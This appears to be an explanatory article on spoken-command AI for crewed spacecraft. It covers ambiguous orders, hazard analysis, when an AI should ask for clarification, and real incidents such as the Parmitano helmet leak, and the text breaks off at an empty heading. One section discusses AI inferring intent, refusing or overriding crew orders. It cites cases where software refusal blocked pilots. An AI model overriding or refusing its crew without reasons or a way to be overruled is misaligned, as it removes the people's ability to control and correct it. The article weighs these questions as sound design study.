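# AI That Takes Spoken Orders on Crewed Spacecraft: Ambiguous Commands, Error Detection and Crew Trust

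## Why a crew far from Earth might talk to its spacecraft

NASA and other space agencies are developing AI systems that astronauts can talk to, mainly for Mars missions, because a crew there would be too far away to hold a conversation with Earth. An astronaut who says "turn the cabin fan down" is giving a natural-language command, which is an order in ordinary speech or writing rather than a fixed code, a button or a menu. Speech is quick and leaves the hands free, but it is also imprecise. A command is ambiguous if it fits more than one action or leaves out something the listener needs to carry it out. An interaction error occurs when the system interprets a command differently from what the crew member meant, when it does something else, or when the crew member misunderstands what it reports.

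Researchers have mostly tried spaceflight systems that answer questions or give advice. They know much less about systems that carry out orders, and least about a primary AI, which runs the spacecraft's main functions itself.

### What mission control does today

The crew of the International Space Station seldom has to solve a serious fault alone. More than 80 specialists are at work on the ground at any given moment, according to Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. They watch the station's data, spot problems, work out a response and follow the astronauts through it step by step. They also send most of the commands.

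Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, counts 22 separate console specialities among controllers, with some 660 years of combined experience. That experience matters because written procedures are what Vera calls "one failure deep", so a second fault on top of the first can leave the crew with nothing to follow. Controllers then have to work out how long they have before the fault does harm, what the next worst failure would be, whether a burst of alarms has a single cause, and what other signs should be present if an alarm is real. Engineers call any unexpected condition or failure in the spacecraft an anomaly, and describe it as unanticipated when no written procedure covers it.

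On 11 December 2013 the pump in one of the International Space Station's two cooling loops shut itself down because the loop had become too cold, putting roughly half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) recount in *Extreme Problem Solving II* how controllers on the ground began restarting the pump within minutes, while the astronauts carried on with their planned day. After half an hour the loop was still too cold, because a valve that controllers had commanded to bypass the cooling completely had jammed. Engineers went through the valve's history and manufacturing data, which existed only on Earth. Parisi and colleagues (2023) add that solving the problem took four shifts of people twelve days and, in the end, a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

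### How distance changes the work

According to ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, a radio signal takes 1.2 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Parisi and colleagues expect a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds for crews on the lunar surface, compared with about 3 seconds for Apollo, because of added delays in the network of antennas that carries the signals.

Even a few seconds of delay matter for some jobs. At a round trip of about 3 seconds, the crew has to do its own piloting. At 5 to 10 seconds, the ground can no longer catch an astronaut's slip as it happens. Somewhere between one and five minutes, the crew has to make urgent decisions alone, such as restarting a critical system that has stopped, and at around ten minutes it takes over all moment-to-moment running of the vehicle. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* gives the same thresholds. Both sources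 label the times notional, and Parisi and colleagues note that no mission data exist for delays above three seconds. They inferred the thresholds from real Apollo and station events by asking where a pause would have broken the exchange.

In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd examined four possible Mars trajectories and found a maximum one-way delay of 21 to 22 minutes on all of them, so a crew can wait about 44 minutes for an answer from Earth. Every trajectory also includes one stretch of two to three weeks in which the Sun disrupts the link. Operators of robotic probes stand their machines down for that period, but they can't do that with a crewed spacecraft. A relay spacecraft off to one side of the Sun could keep the link open, but it would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

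During Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). That close to Earth, a crew can exchange many messages with mission control in 15 minutes. At the far end of a Mars mission, the deadline would have passed before the crew's first message reached Earth.

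Parisi and colleagues worked through the 2013 cooling failure as a thought exercise, imagining that it had happened on the way to Mars, with a 20-minute delay each way. Four astronauts face some 30 alarms. Two restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking them, while the other two decide which equipment to switch off. The ground does not send commands because its information about the ship is out of date. If the crew members fail to notice the jammed valve, they may believe the loop is safe while dangerously cold fluid freezes a heat exchanger and causes an ammonia leak. Parisi and colleagues say simulations are still needed, but the exercise suggests that four people could not manage comfortably.

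In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, included in Karasinski's (2025) review of delay studies, communication delays also made teams significantly slower to repair system failures, mainly when they communicated by voice. However, there were hints that teams with no delay were more prone to incorrect repairs, possibly because having to wait for an answer sometimes stops people from rushing.

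Training cannot close the gap. Wu reports that crews currently train for ten months for each month of flight. At that rate, a Mars mission of about three years would require about thirty years of training, but flight operations experts think crews should plan for two at most.

### What NASA is looking for

NASA calls its approach Earth-independent operations. The aim is crew autonomy, the crew's ability to run the mission and handle failures without live help from Earth. Teams on the ground would still manage everything that is not urgent.

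In January 2026 NASA (2026) asked US companies, universities and other organisations what technology they could already demonstrate for responding to anomalies. The request, which offered no contract, divides the work into five projects: diagnosing known faults, diagnosing faults that nobody has seen before, writing new procedures when no certified one exists, checking that those procedures do not endanger the crew or use up spares the mission will need, and presenting all this to astronauts who are short of time. NASA is testing the tools on power distribution systems, a urine processor and a scrubber, which removes the carbon dioxide the crew breathes out.

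The request includes free-form language in one place, where NASA wants the diagnostic software to take in remarks such as "I smell smoke", or a crew member's hunch that a suspected fault is not the real one. This makes sense because no menu can have an entry for a failure that nobody foresaw, and an astronaut's sense of smell may be the best sensor available. But these remarks are evidence for a diagnosis, not orders. Throughout the request, the crew leads the diagnosis and executes the procedures.

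The National Academies advise the US government on science. An appendix to their report *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) predicts that large language models will run on local hardware, without a link to Earth, and says radiation-proof chips for them are likely if someone pays for the development. Astronauts could then have AI agents manage complex tasks as "a virtual team of support personnel". The appendix is brief, reports no tests and does not discuss how astronauts would give the agents orders. It also warns that a system facing conditions absent from its training data, real or synthetic, may drop to a lower effective level of technical readiness. An unanticipated anomaly is such a condition, so the AI may be least dependable when the crew needs it most.

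### How much authority an AI can hold

The AI in NASA's request is an adviser. It could have less authority or much more, and its level of authority determines how many people have to miss a mistake before the spacecraft acts on it. The cooling pump that stopped in 2013 illustrates these levels.

| Level of authority | What the AI may do | With a stopped pump |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Gives information on request | Reports the loop's temperature when someone asks |
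| Advising | Proposes an action, which the crew carries out through the normal controls | Recommends a restart and displays the procedure |
| Acting after approval | Prepares commands and sends them once a crew member agrees | Lists the restart commands and waits for a yes |
| Acting unless stopped | Announces an action and goes ahead if nobody objects in time | Announces a restart in sixty seconds |
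| Primary AI | Runs the main functions itself, takes orders and reports | Restarts the pump, switches off equipment to limit the heat, and informs the crew |

An AI can have more autonomy for some actions than for others. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a prototype that has different rules for gathering information and for changing the vehicle. The software can select information-gathering steps from a fixed catalogue, such as asking the crew a question or sending a robot to look at something, and a separate layer checks each request. The crew must explicitly authorise changes to the vehicle, except for a few emergency responses that engineers approved in advance. The paper presents the AI as a coordinator and expressly not as a fully autonomous controller of the vehicle.

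Spacecraft already do some things automatically. The pump that shut itself down in 2013 followed a rule that one engineer had written and another could read. A primary AI of the kind discussed here would be a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand, and it would have to make choices that nobody had specified in advance.

### The path of a spoken order

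Astronauts already get expert help by voice, and they repeat instructions back to the speaker so that misunderstandings can be caught before anyone acts, a practice called readback. On Apollo 13, controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the normal procedure for moving navigation data to the lunar module took around 20. The controller who speaks to the crew dictated a shortened version over the radio, and an astronaut repeated it piece by piece, asking each time whether he had it right. Parisi and colleagues, who reproduce the exchange, doubt that it would have worked with even a lunar communication delay. With an AI aboard, the crew could have the same back-and-forth inside the cabin, without a radio delay.

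In an invented example, a ship has two carbon dioxide scrubbers, and a crew member says, "Take the scrubber down and bring up the other one."

A microphone picks up the spoken order along with the noise of the fans and anyone else who is talking. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript, which leaves out whatever the speaker was pointing at. The system then decides what the speaker wants done and to which machine, and makes a plan. It might plan to start the second scrubber, wait until it is drawing air properly, then switch off the first. Next, the system turns the plan into machine commands, which cannot be vague because each one specifies a single valve or switch and its setting. Finally, the system reports to the crew.

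A mistake at any stage is passed to the next as if it were correct. If the transcript contains a wrong word, the interpretation may be a sensible reading of something nobody said. The report can be wrong even if every earlier stage worked. In 2013 ground controllers commanded the valve to full bypass, but it did not move to that position. Software that based its report on the commands it had sent, rather than on sensor readings, would have wrongly reported that the valve was in the right position.

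A large language model is used mainly in the middle of this path and at the end. It is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Older voice controls generally accepted a list of set phrases and failed on anything else. A language model can match almost any wording to an action by drawing on procedures and earlier conversation. It can also propose steps for a situation that no procedure covers, and put the result into readable sentences. *Advanced System Engineering Approaches to Emerging Challenges in Planetary and Deep-Space Exploration* (2025) lists new approaches to unforeseen equipment failures among the promising uses. The same flexibility is also a drawback, because a language model can turn an unclear order into a clear, confidently worded plan without any sign that it has picked one of several readings. When an older system did not recognise a phrase,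 it did nothing, and the astronaut noticed.

Designers can limit which parts of the system receive the model's output. In the prototype of Lopez-Francos and colleagues, only the crew interface uses free-form language. One model transcribes speech and another handles dialogue. The system reads crew reports back for confirmation and stores them in a structured form beside the original words. The other parts of the system exchange only fixed-format messages. After the crew approves, an ordinary program with predictable behaviour runs a prewritten procedure. Another possible safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks each proposed action and can block it.

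The prototype completed a full run of a simulated ammonia alarm, using a real robot but a mock component to reset and made-up gas readings. Its builders claim only that the parts work together, and they have not yet measured whether it improves diagnosis or helps the crew. The astronauts used voice to report observations and give approvals, and nobody gave the system an order as open-ended as the one about the scrubbers.

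### Four ways an order can be unclear

People often speak this loosely and are usually understood. At the end of a moonwalk on Apollo 16, controllers on the ground noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other to "get those down; otherwise, he'll snag them". The order left out what "those" were and how to get them down, but the controllers could see the straps on video, the second astronaut was standing beside them, and the order included a reason.

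The system has less information to help it interpret the scrubber order. It must first work out which scrubber the crew means. If only one is running, "the scrubber" must be that one, because the crew would not ask to switch off a machine that is already off. If both are running at half power, the wording does not show which. Because "the other one" depends on the first choice, a wrong guess would make the system shut down the scrubber the crew wanted to keep and leave the suspect one to clean the air.

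The action can also be ambiguous. "Take down" may mean switch off or unbolt from the wall. Software cannot unbolt the machine, but it might well prepare it for someone who can, by closing valves and cutting all power rather than leaving it on standby. "Bring up" could mean start the second scrubber, fetch it from storage, or show its readings on a screen.

The order of the steps also matters. If the sentence is followed literally, the first scrubber goes off before the second comes on, and for a while nothing removes carbon dioxide from the cabin. Starting the second one first avoids the gap but runs both at once, which the power supply may not allow. The word "and" does not specify the order, because people often mention first whatever is on their mind. With two machines, two senses of "take down" and two sequences, the sentence has eight readings, even if "bring up" has only one meaning.

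The most important information may be missing from the order. It omits when to act, what to do if the second scrubber fails to start, and whether a colleague has a hand inside one of the machines. Above all, it omits the reason. A crew member who smells burning wants the first scrubber off immediately, whatever happens to the air for the next few minutes. On a routine swap, the same crew member would want the second one running properly before anything else changed, but might use the same words.

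## Hazard analysis: how a misunderstood order becomes dangerous

Some interpretations of the scrubber order would only waste the crew's time, while others could leave people breathing bad air. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify the dangerous ones before they build or test anything. They start from the harm they want to prevent and reason backwards to the actions and conditions that could cause it. This produces a list of things the system must not do. Engineers still need tests and operating records to estimate how often the system will misinterpret an order.

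Testing cannot replace hazard analysis. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the odds that it will run that long again are about even, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A three-year Mars mission lasts about 26,000 hours. On that evidence alone, a ship's AI that had completed a full-length rehearsal without failing would have about an even chance of doing the same on the real mission. Engineers who are already 95 per cent sure that a design contains no faults can expect roughly ten times as many further hours from the same test. But Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can be that confident in a learned system, because its inner workings are too opaque. They would rather limit the harm it can do, which requires knowing what that harm would be.

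### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly identify which components might fail and estimate how likely that is. They are poorly suited to misunderstood orders, because the microphone, the software and the valves can all work as designed and still endanger the crew. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*, also covers accidents in which nothing breaks.

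In STPA, a controller is any person or machine that issues commands and gets feedback on the results. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its information about the state of whatever it controls. The scrubber order passes through two controllers. The crew member directs the AI by speaking, and the AI directs the scrubbers by switching power and moving valves. Either controller's process model can be out of date.

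Analysts first list the hazards, which for the scrubbers include too much carbon dioxide in the cabin, power reaching an overheating machine, moving parts near someone's hands and an overloaded power supply. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) limits carbon dioxide to a pressure of 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), averaged over an hour, and lists headaches, poor sleep and blurred vision at 3.5 mmHg. Levels on the International Space Station typically range from 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg (Evans, 2025, *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight*), so the air may already be over the limit when an order is misunderstood.

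Suppose one scrubber is running and the other is on standby. The order then requires two commands, each of which can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the command is unsafe | Switch off the running scrubber | Start the standby scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An overheating scrubber keeps running | Nothing cleans the air once the running scrubber stops |
| Given when it should not be | The standby scrubber is broken, so the cabin loses its only working machine | A crew member has a hand inside the standby scrubber |
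| Given too early, too late or out of order | The running scrubber stops before the standby one is drawing air | The standby scrubber starts while the power supply cannot carry both |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | A lock keeps the scrubber off after the crew needs it again | The standby scrubber stops before the other is back in service |

Each entry is shorthand for a full statement that names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. For example, the AI switches off the running scrubber while the standby scrubber is not removing carbon dioxide, so the gas builds up in the cabin. The context has to describe the real state of the machines, even if the AI's process model differs. Analysts also assume the worst conditions and don't count on safeguards, so they can't remove an entry just because a readback would probably catch the mistake.

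Each entry in the table can be reversed to give a rule for the AI. One such rule is that the AI must not switch off the running scrubber until the standby one is removing carbon dioxide. Another is that it must switch off an overheating scrubber at once. If the crew member smells burning and the standby scrubber is slow to start, the AI cannot obey both rules. A runtime monitor that enforced only the first would block the emergency shutdown. Engineers can decide in advance which hazard takes priority, but the AI still has to find out which situation it is in.

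Leveson and Thomas maintain that a command can be unsafe in only four ways, but the table can still be incomplete because analysts have to think of every dangerous context. A crew can phrase a request in endless ways, but the ship has a limited number of valves and switches, so analysts can apply STPA to the list of commands without listing the possible sentences. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that the hazards of a language model with a specific job are predictable to some extent, whereas a general-purpose model could be asked to do almost anything, anywhere. A primary AI that writes its own procedures falls between the two, because it can combine familiar commands in sequences that nobody has analysed.

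Engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One such analysis, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), examined a safety tool built around a language model and found hazards including a call to the model that left no record and a set of governing rules that changed between runs. On a spacecraft, an order that had worked for months might produce different commands after a software update, and without a record the crew would struggle to find out why. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even the best hazard analysis depends on the skill of the people doing it, so a hazard's absence from the list is weak evidence that it does not exist.

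### Where the error enters, and who can notice it

After analysts list the unsafe commands, they work out how each could come about. One possible cause is that the system mishears a spoken order. Fan noise may mask the "don't" in "don't take the scrubber down yet", and the transcript will then contain a clear order to do the opposite of what the crew member wanted.

Even if the system transcribes an order correctly, it may pick the wrong machine. The International Space Station has had more than one device that people call a scrubber, so an order that says only "the scrubber" could be ambiguous. *Status of the Four Bed Carbon Dioxide Scrubber ISS Technology Demonstration 2023-2024* describes a unit that has supplemented or replaced older systems since October 2021. In May 2025 an astronaut was replacing parts on another device, the experimental Thermal Amine Scrubber, according to NASA (2025).

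Errors can also enter after the system has understood the order. The plan may have the steps in the wrong sequence, or the machine commands may carry the address of the wrong valve. A correct command may reach a valve that has jammed, as happened in the station's cooling loop in 2013. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw is that a controller assumes its earlier commands worked, especially if it gets no feedback.

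A crew can catch a misunderstood order from the system's report only if the report shows which interpretation the AI acted on. Suppose that two scrubbers, one in the laboratory and one by the sleeping quarters, are both running at half power. A crew member wants the laboratory scrubber off, but the AI switches off the other one, turns the laboratory scrubber up to full power and reports, "The scrubber is down and the other one is up." The crew member takes this as confirmation because the same report would be true if the AI had switched off the laboratory scrubber and turned up the other. A report that named the scrubber by the sleeping quarters as the one switched off would have exposed the mistake. For the same reason, a readback that repeats the crew member's own words checks whether the AI transcribed the order correctly, but not whether it interpreted the order correctly.

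Naming the machine doesn't help if the AI's process model is wrong. If someone swapped the two scrubbers' cables during a repair and nobody updated the AI's records, the AI would send the "off" command to what its records list as the laboratory scrubber, and the one by the sleeping quarters would stop. The sensor data would also come back under the wrong name, so the AI would report that the laboratory scrubber had stopped and have readings to support the claim. The crew might discover the error only by noticing which fan had gone quiet.

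A runtime monitor that used the same records would miss the error too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this weakness in self-driving cars. If the main system's model of the road lacks a pedestrian, a safety check that relies on the same model cannot protect that pedestrian. Giving the check its own sensors helps, but the two models will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, causing false alarms.

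Even an accurate sensor can miss a buildup of carbon dioxide. NASA acknowledges that the gas collects in places that fixed sensors do not measure, and Law et al. (2017) give the space behind an equipment rack as an example. After the swap, the AI could report a normal cabin level while an astronaut working behind a rack was getting a headache.

### When to ask and when to act

If the system asked about every order, giving orders by voice would soon be slower than pressing buttons. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from the late 1990s, describes a way to decide when to ask. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the best expected result. A crew member who has given an order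 wants something done, so the spacecraft system can use a simpler version of this method.

Let p be the probability that the system's best reading of the order is correct, W the cost of carrying out a wrong reading, and A the cost of asking. Doing the right thing without asking counts as zero. If the system acts, it pays nothing with probability p and W with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)W on average. Asking costs A every time, after which the system does the right thing. It should therefore act when

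(1 − p)W < A

and ask when the left side is larger. Rearranged, the condition is p > 1 − A/W, which gives the confidence the system needs before it acts. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the units are arbitrary. In the examples below, a question in quiet conditions costs 1 and the system is 97 per cent sure of its reading.

| Situation | W | A | Average cost of acting | Confidence needed | Decision |
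|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake could stop the only working scrubber | 1000 | 1 | 30 | 0.999 | Ask |
| A mistake could turn down the wrong fan | 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Act |
| The scrubber order comes during an emergency | 1000 | 60 | 30 | 0.94 | Act |

In the emergency, the system acts despite a 3 per cent chance of disaster because stopping to ask would do more harm on average. But an emergency can also make mistakes more harmful. If one scrubber is on fire and the system switches off the other, W might be 3000. The average harm from acting would then be 90, so the system should ask first.

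The risk of pausing to ask a question also depends on how quickly conditions are worsening. Law et al. cite a hardware test in which carbon dioxide in a spacesuit could rise by 19.4 mmHg a minute if the suit's scrubber failed. At that rate, the level would rise by about 3 mmHg during a ten-second exchange with the AI, as much as NASA's hourly limit for the cabin. A cabin holds far more air, so its crew would have more time to talk.

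A fixed confidence threshold leaves out all this. A system that asked only when it was less than 95 per cent sure would act in all three cases in the table, including the one where it should ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also concludes, more formally, that a fixed threshold is guaranteed to be best only if the other features of the decision stay constant or the calculation properly averages over them.

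People seem to follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants imagined receiving everyday orders, such as a request to fetch a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, while in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask for clarification on a 100-point scale. Their ratings rose by about 20 points when there was more than one option, but by only about 4 when a mistake would be more serious. These were imagined choices, mostly about household matters, but they suggest that a system that followed the rule exactly might strike astronauts as rather fussy about high-stakes orders.

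The rule also assumes that p is accurate. If the required confidence is 0.999, designers need to know that the system is wrong less than once in a thousand such cases, and checking that takes several thousand comparable orders. They can't rely on asking a language model how sure it is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) found that the stated confidence of six small models carried no information about whether they were right. Designers could instead set the threshold statistically from the system's past errors.

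Pathak and Krishna dropped another assumption, that the person's answer is always clear and correct, in calculating when a robot should ask someone why it had failed at a task. In their simulation, the person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, a vague reply 15 per cent and a wrong cause 5 per cent. The penalty is 3 for asking and 10 for a wrong repair. If answers were perfect, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 70 per cent chance of being right, but with these imperfect answers that threshold falls to 59 per cent.

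The effect is larger when mistakes are more harmful. In the quiet scrubber case, with p at 0.97, suppose the system falls back on its best reading after a vague reply. Asking then has an expected loss of 55.5, made up of 1 for the question, 4.5 for vague replies and 50 for wrong ones. Acting has an expected loss of 30. The system would do better to act on its own reading than to ask someone who answers wrongly one time in twenty. Astronauts should know their own intentions better than that, but a tired one may say yes to "Shall I go ahead?" out of habit. With the same share of vague replies, asking is better only if fewer than about one in forty answers are wrong.

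The system has more than two options. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. The AI could start the standby scrubber, if the power supply allows, and ask before switching anything off. It can also choose which question to ask. Under the method in *Value of Information* (2026), an AI estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and acts once no question would help by more than its penalty. "Is something wrong with it?" may be a better question than "Which one?", because the reason for the order could reveal which machine is meant, what sequence to follow and how urgent the order is.

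### Events that nobody planned for

A crew member smells burning near the running scrubber and orders the AI to swap to the standby, intending to stop the burning. The smell is coming from a power converter that feeds both scrubbers, and no procedure covers that fault. The AI interprets the order correctly and starts the standby scrubber, which sends a further surge of current through the failing converter and makes the burning worse.

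In this invented case, p could be 0.99 or higher whether or not the crew member's order would work, because p is only the probability that the system has understood what she meant. If the system asked, "Do you mean this scrubber?", she would confidently say yes. An order that makes sense under normal conditions can defeat its own purpose when conditions change, and clarification will not fix that if neither she nor the system knows about the change.

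The estimate of p is also least reliable at such times, because a learned system has few or no past examples to base it on. It may match the situation to the nearest familiar one, perhaps a worn-out scrubber, with no drop in the estimate. Suppose it still puts p at 0.97 but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Even for the harmless fan order, the average loss from acting would then be 6, against 1 for asking a question, so the system would act when it should ask.

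More training helps only up to a point. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that hard cases for self-driving cars do not seem to become less frequent as engineers consider more of them. Each is rare, but there are so many that a car keeps meeting new ones. Spacecraft have far fewer operating hours to learn from, so the problem is worse for them. Engineers must also guess at the consequences of a mistake, since nobody has worked out what each command would do to a ship in these rare conditions.

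A system might at least detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs that constantly predict the next sensor readings and treat a large prediction error as a "surprise", which triggers slower and more careful reasoning. In the converter example, an odd voltage on the supply to both scrubbers might be the only warning. The AI could then lower its confidence, prefer actions that the crew can undo, and estimate how long it has before the fault does harm. Mission controllers already make that last estimate, as Vera described, and it is a good guide to the risk of pausing to ask a question. None of this works if the sensor readings look normal despite the anomaly.

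### The words, the intent or an objection

The simplest policy is for the AI to carry out the words as spoken. This makes the AI predictable, so a crew member who says "close valve four" can plan on valve four closing. It also lets the crew act on information the software lacks, such as how the cabin smells. The policy typically fails when the AI follows an order that harms the person who gave it, as when it performs the steps of the scrubber order in the sequence they were spoken.

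Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a method for reasoning from a user's intent, which she developed with Stone for robots that guide blind people. The robot starts with a standing goal, such as keeping its user safe. It interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it and checks that plan against its goals. If they conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks the user or overrides the order. For example, if a left turn is safe but would lead to a crossing the user cannot manage, the robot can suggest another route early. A ship's AI reasoning this way would infer that the crew wants clean air throughout the swap and start the standby scrubber first.

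An AI that infers a crew member's purpose may get it wrong. If the crew member orders a scrubber shut down because it is on fire, delaying the shutdown for a smooth handover keeps feeding the fire. Leveson and Thomas give a military example in which a pilot tried to fire a dummy missile as a test, but the software was designed to choose a better-placed missile and launched a live one. Inferring intent is safest for details the speaker left out and much riskier when the system replaces something the speaker specified. In either case, the AI should tell the crew what it has assumed.

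An objection makes sense when the system has relevant information that the crew lacks. The usual example is a guide dog, which will refuse an order to step into the road if it sees a car approaching. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this formally, with a leader who proposes actions and a follower who may obey or disobey to prevent harm. Similarly, the AI with an odd voltage reading knows something the crew doesn't, so it should mention the converter before starting the second scrubber.

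Refusing a valid order can also be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe airliners that ran off the runway after landing because software didn't receive the expected signals from the wheels and blocked reverse thrust. The lockout was meant to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. The pilots knew they had landed, but they had no quick way to get the software to allow it.

Whether the crew can overrule a refusal is therefore crucial. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine must always give reasons for refusing, and that the user's right to insist should depend on those reasons. Users could override a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects other people nearby, who have not accepted the risk. Almost every hazard in a sealed cabin is shared, so a strict version of this rule would stop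 an astronaut from overruling the AI on anything to do with air, even if the AI was relying on a faulty sensor. But the other people at risk are on board and can be consulted. Requiring a second crew member to agree to the override would solve much of this problem, although it would take time.

Slavkovik and colleagues also list five tests, proposed by Briggs and Scheutz, for a robot to apply before accepting an order. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether now is the right time, whether its role obliges it to, and whether the task breaks any rule or moral principle. To apply these tests, the robot must already know what the task is. If a command is ambiguous, it would have to test each reading, which could help because a reading that fails is often not what the speaker meant. But the robot should not drop a reading just because it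 looks dangerous. In an emergency, a crew may deliberately order something that would otherwise be reckless, such as shutting off its only source of clean air.

A manual switch on each scrubber would let the crew act without going through the AI. On some aircraft, pilots can similarly bypass the automatic controller and work the brakes directly. But if no sensor registers that the crew has switched a scrubber off, the AI's process model will still show it as running, and the AI may pick the wrong machine the next time someone mentions "the other one".

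## Accident and incident records

The burning converter and the swapped cables were invented, but real spacecraft often have unexpected problems too. *Extreme Problem Solving*, a paper by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, reports 362 anomalies across the 11 crewed Apollo missions, about 33 per mission. It also reports 67 high-priority anomalies on the International Space Station from 2002 to 2019, including 18 failures in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis. The station figures leave out minor faults, so they can't be compared with Apollo's.

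Eighteen urgent failures in 18 years is one a year. If a Mars ship had failures at random at the same rate, its crew would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing a three-year mission without one. This estimate is rough at best, because the station is larger than any planned Mars ship and gets regular deliveries of spare parts. Its crew can also call on the specialists in mission control, as they did in the cooling failure of 2013. McTigue and colleagues give no separate figure for failures that no written procedure covered, or that somebody made worse by misunderstanding a message.

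Accident reports describe such misunderstandings in great detail, often second by second, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't count the messages that people understood correctly. (Researchers who listen to routine air traffic recordings can count both, and have measured how often pilots' readbacks contain mistakes.) The reports also mostly cover disasters and narrow escapes, so a vague phrase that does no harm doesn't appear in them. The cases below are therefore better evidence of how a misunderstanding gets past people's checks than of how often it does.

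### Water in a spacesuit helmet

On 9 July 2013 the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano came back from his first spacewalk with between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet. Some listeners then heard him say "I didn't drink at all" and others heard "I didn't drink it all", according to NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the official investigation. His drink bag held about a litre. If he had drunk nothing, a leak from the bag could account for all the water, but if he had drunk some of it, that explanation was harder to believe. Both sentences made sense, so neither group had reason to suspect that it had misheard.

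The crew thought that Parmitano had squeezed his drink bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin while leaning forward in the airlock. Mission control accepted this explanation and had him use a new bag. Many people there believed that drink bags leaked, although the investigators never found out why. Several were also reluctant to start a formal inquiry because they expected it to be slow and to interfere with the next spacewalk, a week later.

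Forty-four minutes into that spacewalk, Parmitano radioed that he could feel a lot of water on the back of his head, and added, "I don't think it is from my bag." The transmission was clear, but some people on the ground seem to have taken in only the first half. They asked him whether the water had come from the bag. He began to doubt himself, and five minutes after his first call he said that the bag was his only guess. Five minutes later he reported, unprompted, that the leak was not from the bag and was getting worse. Three minutes after that, the flight director, who leads mission control, said it "sounds like the water source was the drink bag". Parmitano had just emptied the bag by drinking what was left in it.

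Mission control ended the spacewalk about 23 minutes after Luca Parmitano first reported water in his helmet. On his way back to the airlock, the water spread over his eyes, ears and nose, his radio began to cut out, and he found his way by feeling along his safety tether. *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (Hansen, 2019), a review by the chairman of the investigation, says mission control learned how much danger he had been in only when he described it several hours later.

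The water came from the suit's cooling system. Debris had blocked small holes in a device that separates water from the air supply, so water spilled into the air flowing to the helmet. A drink bag can leak about a litre at most, but the suit could have released more than four.

Parmitano's first answer was right, but a question about the drink bag, meant as a check, led him to replace it with a wrong one. An AI that asks "Is it the drink bag?" could mislead an unsure crew member in the same way, and would then treat the reply as independent confirmation of its own guess. A more open question might have worked better. The investigators note that nobody seems to have discussed the temperature of the water, which could have suggested that the bag wasn't the source.

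Better listening might not have been enough, though. Nobody in engineering, operations or safety knew that this failure could put so much water in a helmet, and NASA's investigators concluded that the fixation on the drink bag did not by itself explain why the ground team failed to see how serious the leak was. Another clue was that the suit's carbon dioxide sensor failed 38 minutes into the spacewalk, probably because of moisture. Such sensors sometimes failed when damp, but almost always near the end of a long spacewalk, and the team dismissed the early failure as routine.

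The checklist on Parmitano's sleeve had an entry for excessive water in the helmet. Its only instruction was to contact mission control, whose reply could come too late to help an astronaut on Mars.

A second close call came when the crew tried to dry out the suit with a vacuum cleaner, following a new procedure from mission control. With the suit's oxygen control set to "off", everyone expected the emergency oxygen tank to stay shut, but the suction pulled its valve partly open. Pure oxygen flowed into the running vacuum cleaner and could have started a fire. The crew had understood the instructions. The people who wrote them had checked the vacuum cleaner's fit on a non-working suit but had not tried the procedure on a working one. An AI that writes procedures for unanticipated anomalies would face the same problem with no spare suit to test them on, and a readback would not reveal the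 mistake.

The investigators made 49 recommendations, including a rule for responding to water in a helmet and a review of every procedure that tells the crew to check with mission control. Hansen reports that NASA developed a set response, along with an absorbent pad for the helmet and a snorkel that lets an astronaut breathe if the helmet floods. The pad and snorkel don't depend on anyone interpreting a message correctly.

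### "At take-off"

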